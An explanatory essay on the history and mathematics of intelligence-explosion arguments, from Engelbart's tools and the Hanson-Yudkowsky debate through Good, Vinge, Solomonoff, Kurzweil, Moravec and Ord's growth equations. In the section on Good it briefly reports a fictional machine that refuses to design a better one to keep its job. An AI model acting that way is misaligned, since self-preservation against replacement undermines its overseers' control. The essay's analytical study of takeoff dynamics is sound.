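People adopted Engelbart's tools without following his plan for them. By the time he wrote his own history of the work, Engelbart (1986) was at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas. *Douglas Carl Engelbart developing the underlying concepts for contemporary computing* describes an industry that mostly ignored his vision while unknowingly implementing his ideas for twenty years. Sitaker estimates that even office workers only began to adopt them after 20 years, and that wider society took about 40.

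People mostly adopted Engelbart's artifacts without the training. His 1962 report describes a fictional user who enters 180 words a minute by pressing keys in combination, with single strokes for common words. Sitaker reports, based on anecdotes, that real users of the team's handsets reached about 50 words a minute. The mouse, which a beginner can learn in minutes, was adopted far more widely.

In 2002 Engelbart called the previous fifty years of progress in computing stunning, but still thought the largest benefit had not arrived. He wanted computers to help groups of people solve hard problems together. He had worked with a network of disaster-response organisations whose members found computers very useful but struggled to share information between their systems. He blamed reliance on the market and an obsession with ease of use. He pointed out that a tricycle is easier to ride than a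 bicycle, but people who learn to ride a bicycle get much more out of it.

### Hanson's test case and Yudkowsky's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who counts only four meta-innovations in the history of growth, saw Engelbart's laboratory as a test of the feedback loop. He raised the example in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself and overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and comments.

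Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that improve one another, so that tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson then argued that Engelbart had come closer to such a plan than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart understood very early what computers could do for thinking, had a skilled team, and deliberately used its tools to make better tools. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never claimed his team would take over the world. But if a head start and a tight cycle of tool improvement were enough to produce a runaway lead, Engelbart's laboratory should have gained one, and it did not come close. Its tools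 did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to do what UberTool could not.

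Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive" because they left the users' brains unchanged. He arranged the causes of progress as a tree. Evolution shaped the brain, the brain produces methods such as science, the methods produce knowledge, and people use the knowledge to build things such as bridges. A change near the root affects everything above it. He argued that a mouse makes a difference only near the top, but that this would change if every click raised the user's IQ by a point.

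The disagreement depends largely on what makes intellectual work slow. Suppose Engelbart expected easy cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive. If he had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Yudkowsky thinks most of the effort goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which the brain does by processes that people can't observe and a word processor can't improve.

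Licklider, by contrast, recorded spending 85% of his time on tasks a computer could help with. But even if he was typical, computers could make people like him at most about seven times as productive, unless they also sped up the other 15%. Sitaker's experience is consistent with such a limit. His laptop could multiply about 2.5 million times as fast as Stretch, an IBM supercomputer of the early 1960s, but in 2018 he still worked out most new ideas with typed notes, pencil and paper, much as he would have in 1962.

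Yudkowsky had put the gain from modern computer tools at about 10%, which he thought was generous. In a comment on the post *Recursion Magic*, Hanson asked whether he really believed this of an office worker, even one whose job was to create better computer tools. Hanson also asked why only changes to the brain should count as recursive, since every time people learn to change something new, they gain more ways to change everything else.

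Yudkowsky answered that only gains that lead to further gains matter here. A compiler can become, for example, 50% faster by translating its own code, but only once, because the faster version is no better at finding improvements. He borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. For tools, k is the size of each further gain relative to the gain that made it possible. If k is 0.5, a first gain of 10 points leads to another 5, then 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. If k is 0.1, the total is about 11. The gains die away unless k is at least 1. Yudkowsky thought that k for Engelbart's tools was far below 1.

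His reply is a good explanation of how the loop could exist and still be weak, but he had no measurements either. The 10% and the tenfold overestimate were illustrations, and he admitted that he was inferring a lot that Engelbart hadn't stated, all from a single paper.

Hanson's test is also incomplete because Engelbart did not follow the UberTool plan. UberTool keeps its tools secret, while Engelbart showed his to a thousand competitors and potential users and wanted organisations to share their methods of improvement. Hanson listed information leaks among the things that stop one competitor from getting far ahead. Engelbart's ideas could therefore have sped up the whole computer industry without giving his own team a lead. Chip designers, for example, need existing computers to design the next generation of chips. The team's lack of a lead is evidence against the idea that a small group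 could get far ahead of everyone else, but it is weak evidence about how much the tools sped up progress in general.

The loss of funding complicates the test further, because Engelbart's experiment ended after little more than a decade and the gains may not have had time to build up. But a team whose tools had made it several times as productive should have found it easier to keep its sponsors, so the early end is slight evidence against a strong loop. Hanson's case does show that a clear vision, a skilled team and a deliberate loop are not enough to produce a runaway lead.

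It can't show what would happen if the tools improved the part of the work that Engelbart left to the brain. The writer Vernor Vinge later listed intelligence amplification as a possible route to greater-than-human intelligence. If Yudkowsky is right about the typewriter, handling symbols faster won't get people much closer to that, and they will need tools that help them have better ideas.

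## Machines that design better machines

Engelbart gave people better tools without changing their brains. Other writers expected inventors themselves to improve, either because machines would take over the inventing or because people would become cleverer.

The best-known early remark about runaway progress appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend, a mathematician who worked on the theory of computing in its first years. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and gave no date or mechanism. He did not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of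 automata towards the end of his life.

Von Neumann also saw reasons why progress might falter. According to Ulam, he regretted that it no longer seemed possible for one person to know more than a third of pure mathematics in any depth. He also worried that people might one day lose interest in science. Cleverer inventors could help with the first problem, and Good's argument starts from this possibility.

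### Good's argument and its weakest step

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made an argument that takes up only a few lines of a long paper on memory and meaning. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
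2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. The machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first of them would be the last invention that people need ever make.

If people managed to build a machine much better at design than they are, it is fairly safe to infer that the machine could improve on its own design. But Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of people might work on such a machine for decades. A machine that beats the best engineer at every task could still make slower progress than a whole industry, unless its owners could afford to run many copies.

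The most debatable step in Good's argument is the one from a single better machine to an explosion, which he said would "unquestionably" follow. Each machine can be better than its designer while the improvements shrink towards zero. Good did not discuss this possibility.

Good did come close to it when he discussed costs. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He was assuming that doubling the money would take a machine from average intelligence to far beyond any genius. If it takes a thousand times the money, the first ultraintelligent machine might still be worth building, but each successor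 could be very hard to pay for.

Good's conclusion depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, though he was unsure whether its value would be positive or negative.

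Good thought people would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. Until then, he expected the best intellectual results to come from people and computers working very closely together, and he hoped these successes would attract money for the next stage. On this view, tools like Engelbart's would help start the explosion even if they could not sustain it themselves.

### Vinge's faster way of testing ideas

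The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge came to the subject through a problem in his own work. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine Omni, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first attempt at the idea in print. In the passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

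This early statement is mostly about prediction. If cleverer minds make the decisions, people can't predict those decisions, however fast or slowly technology moves. Vinge added a claim about speed ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine a course of action and reject it without suffering the consequences. Other animals also adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out every variation in the world. For example, a species may need hundreds of generations to evolve thicker fur, while a cold hunter can think of wearing a bear's skin and try one on the same evening.

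Vinge expected greater-than-human minds to run such mental tests much faster still, which would greatly speed up progress. He saw no reason why this progress would not include creating even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He called this an exponential runaway, but if each step takes less time than the last, the growth is faster than exponential.

The comparison is good evidence that a new way of testing ideas can be enormously faster than an old one. It is much weaker evidence that more such jumps will follow, because the human mind produced only one. People used their faster thinking to make clothes, ships and computers, but their brains stayed much the same. Vinge's claim about ever shorter steps depends on the new minds being able to build a better thinker, which people have not yet done. Some experiments would also remain, because an imagined test is useful only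 if the thinker knows enough about the world to get the right result.

He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, become a superhuman intelligence.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

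Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. That may have been true in 1993, but a cycle in which tools help people build better tools needs people who can design a better workstation, and a top test mark does not give someone that ability.

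Vinge also distinguished a mind that runs faster from one that thinks better. If an engineer's mind ran a million times faster, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. But he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. His comparison with natural selection is about speed, so it supports the prospect of very fast engineers better than that of minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond dogs'.

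Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. But he was less certain than Good that ever better minds would follow. If people could not automate the work of designing better hardware, he expected computers to level off at a very high level of performance and progress to end there.

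Vinge (2005) suggested in a talk that the best possible effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a computer 10 times as fast as the original raises a program's effectiveness from 1 to 2, engineers would need one 100 times as fast as the original to reach 3 and one 1,000 times as fast to reach 4. Hardware could then improve exponentially for decades while the programs that help design it improved by the same small amount with each tenfold increase in speed.

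### Drexler's automated engineers

Good's argument requires a machine that surpasses people at everything. The engineer K. Eric Drexler assumed less in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book about building things molecule by molecule. He argued that automated engineering would speed up every other technology. A machine that designs pumps, circuits and enzymes doesn't need to write poetry or hold a conversation, so people might build one well before Good's machine.

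Drexler's version also makes it easier to see how the gain spreads. Good described a very intelligent machine designing better machines of the same kind, but said little about how the rest of technology would benefit. Engineers work in nearly every industry, so a machine that does their work can help all of those industries directly, even if it never becomes more intelligent.

Automated engineers speed up their own work indirectly. They run on computers and also design them, so a better chip lets them examine more designs for the next one. If an automated engineer can test 1,000 random chip layouts a day, and the quality of the layouts follows a bell curve, the best will be on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A chip twice as fast would let it test 2,000, and the best of those would be on average about 3.4 above the mean. Doubling the computing power therefore improves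 the best layout only slightly, not enough to double the speed again.

A good engineer, human or automated, who understands why one layout overheats can skip all the others with the same fault. To keep the loop strong, automated engineers would have to improve their understanding as well as their speed, which brings Drexler's argument closer to Good's. Drexler would probably not have objected, since Vinge reports that he too expected superhuman intelligences in the near future. But even if the loop weakened, a single generation of automated engineers could greatly speed up the rest of technology.

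### The proportionality thesis

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the assumption that Good needed and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given gain in intelligence yields at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a later version, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. So if people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are, it should be able to build one 10% more intelligent than itself.

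In the table, human designers score 100 and their first machine scores 110. The rows differ only in how each later percentage gain compares with the one before.

| Size of each gain | 1st machine | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth smaller than the last (10%, 8%, 6.4%) | 110 | 119 | 126 | 138 | 154 |
| The same as the last (10%, 10%, 10%) | 110 | 121 | 133 | 161 | 259 |
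| A fifth larger than the last (10%, 12%, 14.4%) | 110 | 123 | 141 | 200 | 953 |

The three rows look so alike for the first three machines that an observer who saw only those would find it hard to tell which row they belonged to. In the top row, every machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good said, but there is no explosion because the scores never pass about 163, no matter how many more machines follow.

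The thesis doesn't specify how fast the gains come. It allows for a 10% gain every week or every thirty years, but only the weekly gain would look like an explosion to people living through it.

The argument also assumes that "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning. An IQ score ranks a person among other people, so it can't measure how far a machine exceeds all of them. A machine might solve ten times as many routine design problems as an engineer but be no better at the one problem that holds up the next machine. The only ability that matters to the argument is designing a better designer, and nobody knows how closely other mental abilities correlate with it.

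### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky framed this as a question about returns on investment. An AI can work on improving its own thinking, by writing better algorithms or obtaining more and faster computers, and he asked how much further improvement each improvement would produce. He called this quantity k, as he had in his debate with Hanson, and said that he meant the comparison with nuclear fission only as a simple starting point.

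The fission example also shows how delays affect the speed of growth. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because a small share of them came out only after a delay. At the same k without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement resembles the slow reaction. One that can rewrite its own software, or rent more computers within hours, could go through many rounds of improvement before the factory was finished.

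Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. A system that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w, so adding that return to the next round hardly helps. With 1,000 units of work and logarithms to base ten, the return is 3. If the system adds those 3 units to the next round, the return rises only to 3.0013. In this outcome, millions of minds like von Neumann's would achieve little more than one such mind.

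In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, although it is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover. On this view, there is no reason to expect silicon minds to behave differently, and any single AI would contribute little compared with billions of people. Growth would speed up gradually as AIs took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

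In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. Yudkowsky defended this view with evidence from human evolution. If each further gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much work from natural selection, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Natural selection kept producing large gains without becoming a better designer, so a designer that does improve should do even better.

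This is reasonable evidence against the fizzle, at least for minds up to the human level. It is much weaker evidence about minds beyond that level, where the next gains could get steeply harder. Yudkowsky himself called this short version "incredibly oversimplified", and no one can measure whether the two steps were equally large. Evolution also works by trial and error on living bodies, so an improvement that was easy for evolution may be hard for an engineer, and vice versa.

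His other argument applies his reply to Hanson about Engelbart's tools to all of economic history. Farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but people could not use those gains to build better brains. He concluded that an AI able to improve its own hardware and algorithms should grow much faster than human economies have. This weakens the case for the combustion, since steady growth among people with unchanged brains may be a poor guide to growth among minds that can be changed. But it does not show that the changes would keep bringing gains, because an AI might find a few large improvements in its software and then run out.

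Yudkowsky acknowledged that people do not understand well how hard it is to improve a general AI, and he did not expect a calculation as exact as Fermi's. Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as an open problem that someone would have to estimate. He wanted each side to state its assumptions formally enough for historical evidence to count against them.

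### An explosion and a general speed-up

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "singularity". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings that writers have given it, including accelerating change, technology that helps people develop better technology, and Good's intelligence explosion. Sandberg notes that writers often combine these meanings as if one implied the others.

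A general speed-up can happen without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's example is a model that Hanson published in 1998, in which companies run software copies of scanned human brains. A company that needs more skilled workers buys more computers and runs more copies. Hanson concluded that the world economy would then double every few months. No worker in the model is more intelligent than people alive today, and the growth depends instead on how cheaply companies can copy a mind.

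An intelligence explosion could also begin while invention in general speeds up very little. An AI in one laboratory might redesign itself for a month and become far better at designing AI, but farms, hospitals and steelworks would go on as before until someone used its ideas. Sandberg separates local explosions, in which one system or small group pulls ahead, from global ones, in which the whole economy changes. Vinge made a related distinction between a soft takeoff that lasts years and a hard one that might take less than 100 hours.

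Machines could overtake people even if their progress never accelerated. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. Suppose all people score between 90 and 110 on some scale, and machines start at 0 and gain 5 points a year. The machines score below everyone for 18 years, then pass everyone from the least to the most able in the next four. This would look like a sudden leap to people, although the machines improved at the same rate throughout. To tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun, an observer would have to measure whether each generation of machines improved the next by more, or sooner, than the previous generation did.

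## When the feedback accelerates and when it fades

Vinge, Good and Yudkowsky argued mostly in words about whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. Between 1985 and 2005, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote equations for this feedback. Their equations look different, but most are close to one that economists use for the growth of knowledge. In that equation, a single exponent determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

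### One equation and three outcomes

Let X be the stock of knowledge and t the time in years. The equation is

dX/dt = gX^φ

The left side is the amount of knowledge people are adding per year at a given moment. g sets the general pace. The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) is the returns to knowledge, or how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the making of new knowledge. At φ = 0, people add the same amount every year, however much they already know. At φ = 1, doubling what a society knows doubles the amount it adds per year. The same doubling multiplies the yearly amount by about 1.4 at φ = 0.5 and by about 2.8 at φ = 1.5.

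In the table, X starts at 1 and g is 0.02, so knowledge begins by growing 2% a year in every row.

| φ | First three doublings of X, in years | X after 10 years | X after 50 years | X after 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41, 59, 83 | 1.21 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 35, 35, 35 | 1.22 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 29, 21, 15 | 1.23 | 4.0 | 100 |

Each doubling requires twice as much new knowledge as the one before. At φ = 1, people also produce it twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At φ = 0.5, they produce it only 1.4 times as fast, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. At φ = 1.5, they produce it 2.8 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. These times add up to 100 years, so X becomes infinite at year 100.

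After ten years, the three societies would have almost the same amount of knowledge. Within a century, one would have four times as much as it started with, and another's knowledge would have become infinite.

For any φ other than 1, Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, give the solution

X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ))

where X₀ is the starting stock. If φ is greater than 1, the part in square brackets shrinks to zero after X₀^(1−φ) / ((φ − 1)g) years, and X becomes infinite. With the numbers in the table that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years.

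The economist Robert Solow objected that theories of steady growth need φ to be exactly 1. Hakenes and Irmen strengthened the objection by running the equation backwards. At φ = 0.5, the society in the table would have had no knowledge 100 years before the start, and then begun to learn from nothing. They considered this as absurd as infinite knowledge in the future. Only φ = 1 avoids both, and there is no reason for the real exponent to be exactly 1.

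Sandberg argued that a growth equation need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, yet astronomers use it successfully where it applies. An equation with φ = 1.5 could likewise describe several decades well and fail before year 100. He also noticed that economists tended to choose equations that exclude explosive growth because they found such growth unrealistic. If so, the absence of explosions from their models is no evidence that explosions can't happen.

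Knowledge keeps growing even when the exponent φ is below 1. At φ = 0.5, the growth rate falls from 2% to 1% a year over the first century and approaches zero without reaching it. A growing number of researchers can make up for this slowdown. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the growth rate settles at λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the population and λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra researchers raise output. If λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and the population grows by 1% a year, knowledge grows by 2% a year. So an observed 2% could come from φ = 1 with a constant number of researchers, or from φ = 0.5 with 1% more of them every year. In the second case, growth would slow as soon as the population stopped growing.

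Useful facts to discover could also run out. Sandberg describes a model in which their number is limited, so knowledge follows an S-curve that is steepest when people know half of them. The early part of this curve looks much like exponential growth (φ = 1), so a good exponential fit is weak evidence of how long the growth will last.

### Solomonoff's community of researchers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered a world in which engineers can build machines about as good at computer science as people are. The machines then join the human researchers. He used two equations:

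dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The symbols have the following meanings:

- c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines. It equals 1 at the start.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
- R is the yearly spending on AI machines. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole original community.
- A says how quickly a community of size 1 improves x.

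So the community grows faster when people spend more or when each dollar buys more computing. The rate of change of ln x, the natural logarithm of x, is the growth rate of x. Under the second equation, doubling the size of the community therefore doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper.

Solomonoff assumed that the original community doubles x every four years. Doubling x raises ln x by ln 2, so ln x rises by a quarter of that each year. This gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

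He printed the combined equation without the steps, but they are short. Since ln x rises at the growth rate of x, the second equation can also be written dx/dt = Acx. Dividing dc/dt by dx/dt gives dc/dx = R/(Ac), so Ac dc = R dx. Adding up both sides from the starting point, where c and x are 1, gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). The growth of the community is Rx, and therefore

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

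When c is large, the c² term far outweighs the rest, and the community grows as it would at φ = 2. This exponent follows from the feedback loop Solomonoff described rather than from a direct choice. In that loop, more researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing makes more researchers affordable. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a definite date.

| R | Years to infinity as Solomonoff printed them | Years by exact integration |
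|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

His figures are slightly too high, but not by enough to matter. Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the infinity by only 17 years, because the price of computing keeps falling.

Solomonoff thought R = 0.1 a reasonable value. It corresponds to spending $10 million a year when 10,000 machines, each as capable as a person, cost $100 million in total, a price he expected to see about forty years later. At this value, the community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. Growth from a hundredfold to infinity takes only six more weeks, barely enough time to order new computers.

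Solomonoff warned readers not to take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations" as the date approaches. He had the least trust in his assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Engineers had managed this only by moving to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming for several more factors of ten, but admitted that beyond those he had only faith based on past performance. He still thought a hundredfold increase in the 11 years was very likely.

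A small change to his second equation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose each doubling of x takes twice as much research as the last, so that d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x, while the starting values and the initial doubling time of four years stay the same. At R = 0.1, the community then settles into exponential growth, doubling about every 5.3 years, and after 11 years it is less than four times its original size. The feedback loop remains, but the increasing difficulty of the research reduces the exponent from 2 to 1. If the difficulty rises faster still, growth is slower than exponential. Solomonoff had no figures for research productivity, though economists have since measured it in several industries.

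In an afterthought printed with the paper, he suggested why the feedback might be stronger than he had assumed. Human scientists work together through speech and writing, which carry very little information compared with what goes on in their heads. The parts of a large machine could share all their information in full detail. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to do much more than n times as much research. He offset this against his other afterthought, that the hardware might cost three to ten times his estimate.

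### Kurzweil's growing budget

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used three quantities: W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V for the computing power that a given sum buys, and N for the total amount spent on computing. In a slightly simpler notation than his, the model begins with two assumptions:

V = pW

dW/dt = qV

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = pW, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = qV, where p and q are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = pqW. This is the case φ = 1, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

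Kurzweil believed that computers had improved faster than that. By his count, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. To explain the shrinking doubling times, he added the money. If spending grows exponentially as N = e^(st), and new knowledge depends on the total amount of computing, then

dW/dt = qNV = pq·e^(st)·W

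The growth rate of knowledge is now pq·e^(st), which itself grows exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(pq/s)(e^(st) − 1)]

Mathematicians call this a double exponential. If knowledge initially grows by 2% a year, as in the earlier table, and spending grows by 5% a year, the first three doublings take about 20, 10 and 7 years. After a century, W is about 4 × 10²⁵ times its original value, which is enormous but finite.

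Sandberg objected that spending in these equations grows independently of knowledge. Better computers make people richer and are more worth buying, so growing knowledge should itself raise the budget. If N were proportional to W, the equation would become dW/dt = pqW², with φ = 2, and at the same starting rate W would become infinite at year 50. Kurzweil included this link when he stated his law in words, writing that as a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. His equations omit the link, which is why W stays finite at every date in them.

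Sandberg's view that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would have essentially the same effect is slightly too strong. If N rises only with the logarithm of W, growth is still doubly exponential and W stays finite. But even a weak power of W is enough to make W infinite in finite time, since spending in proportion to W^0.1 gives φ = 1.1.

If spending keeps growing faster than the economy, it must eventually take up the whole economy, and after that it can grow only as fast as the economy does. The growth in spending, Kurzweil's second exponential, is therefore the part of his model most likely to end early, unless knowledge also makes the economy grow faster.

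Three doubling times are too few to show which equation is right, because doubling times shrink both in double-exponential growth and in growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil's figures also measure computing power rather than knowledge. He got W by assuming that the two are proportional.

### Moravec's equations for Vinge's idea

Kurzweil called it conservative to assume that computing power is proportional to knowledge, because innovations often multiply one another's effects. Moravec (1999) had built this multiplication into his model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Suppose engineers find an algorithm that needs half as much computation, a processor design that computes twice as much with the same number of gates, and a circuit technique that fits twice as many gates into a given space. A computer that uses all three is eight times as fast.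 Moravec therefore assumed that computer speed V rises exponentially with knowledge W, and chose his units so that the constants disappear, giving V = e^W.

He then worked out what happens when different researchers produce the knowledge:

- People alone add knowledge at a steady rate, so dW/dt = 1. Speed grows as V = e^t. This is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power as engineers make transistors smaller.
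- Computers alone add knowledge in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, with time counted as a negative number that rises towards zero. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and infinite at t = 0.
- People and computers work together, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which is also infinite at t = 0.

Moravec considered the combined case, in which people and computers both do research, the most realistic. For a long time computers contribute almost nothing, and their speed follows Moore's law. When their speed, V, reaches 1, they contribute as much as people. From then on, computer speed becomes infinite in the time people working alone would have needed to double it once. If people alone would have doubled it every two years, it would become infinite two years after computers reached half the research. This is a mathematical version of Vinge's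 idea that each step takes less time than the one before.

Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He tried weaker links, such as speed that rises exponentially with the square root of knowledge, and the infinity remained. It disappeared with V = W, which gives exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's simplest model, but came back with V = W². That last case requires only that the speed and number of computers each grow in proportion to knowledge, since total computing power is the product of the two.

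In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec checked the cases between V = W and V = W², where he had expected growth to be tame. He wrote the exponent of W as (n + 1)/n and found, to his surprise, that growth reaches infinity at time n. That time moves further away as the exponent approaches 1, but the infinity disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

How far φ is above 1 matters a great deal in practice. With the earlier starting rate of 2% a year, X becomes infinite after 50 years at φ = 2, after 500 years at φ = 1.1 and after 5,000 years at φ = 1.01. After the first century, a society with φ = 1.01 would have only about 2% more knowledge than one with φ = 1. People could live with an exponent above 1 for many generations without noticing. An argument for explosive growth within decades therefore needs an exponent well above 1 or a very fast starting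 rate.

### Kurzweil's doubt about exponents above 1

Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he found it "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds" that knowledge should grow as a power of itself greater than 1. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) explained that he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and that he thought the historical data fitted a double exponential.

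The argument from a finite world proves less than he wanted. A double exponential also outgrows any finite world, just a little later. In the example with 5% growth in spending, W exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe after about 123 years. If a double exponential could still hold for the next few decades despite that, so could an exponent above 1, as long as the infinity it predicts is further away.

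Kurzweil's alternative was growth in proportion to W × log W, which he explained by analogy with the value of a network. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, a system for connecting computers, had proposed that a network's value grows with the square of the number of users. Kurzweil thought this exaggerated, because he would not find the Internet twice as useful if it had twice as many users. He suggested that its value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, which makes the total value of a network with n users proportional to n × log n. If a network grows from 1,000 users to 2,000, its total value becomes 2.2 times as large, compared with four times under Metcalfe's rule.

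This is a sensible view of networks, but a network's value to its users is different from how fast people discover how to build better computers. Moravec's case of more and faster computers describes the research more directly, and it leads to an exponent of 2.

Moravec's later note shows how sensitive Kurzweil's conclusion is to the exact growth equation. If dX/dt = X(1 + ln X), with X = 1 at the start, growth is doubly exponential and X is always finite. If the factor in brackets is squared, X becomes infinite at t = 1. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the general test in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The time X takes to grow by a small amount is that amount divided by the current speed of growth. If these times have a finite total as X grows to infinity, X becomes infinite after that total time. When the speed of growth is X log X, the total is infinite, though only just,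 so X stays finite at every date.

Ord thinks X log X could describe AI research if X is the number of AI researchers and each gains a little from the others' work. But he calls the range of such cases narrow, and growth could easily fall outside it if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work.

### Improvement takes time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, with no delay like the one that slowed growth in Fermi's reactor. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of the feedback loop takes, and shows that including it completely changes the result.

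Take φ = 1.5 and g = 0.02 again, but let new knowledge become useful only at the end of each ten-year round. In the first round X rises from 1 to 1.2, because people work at the original speed throughout. By year 100, when the continuous equation has reached infinity, X is only about 23. By year 150 it is about 12,600. Growth is still super-exponential, but X is finite at every date because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds have passed. This holds for any exponent.

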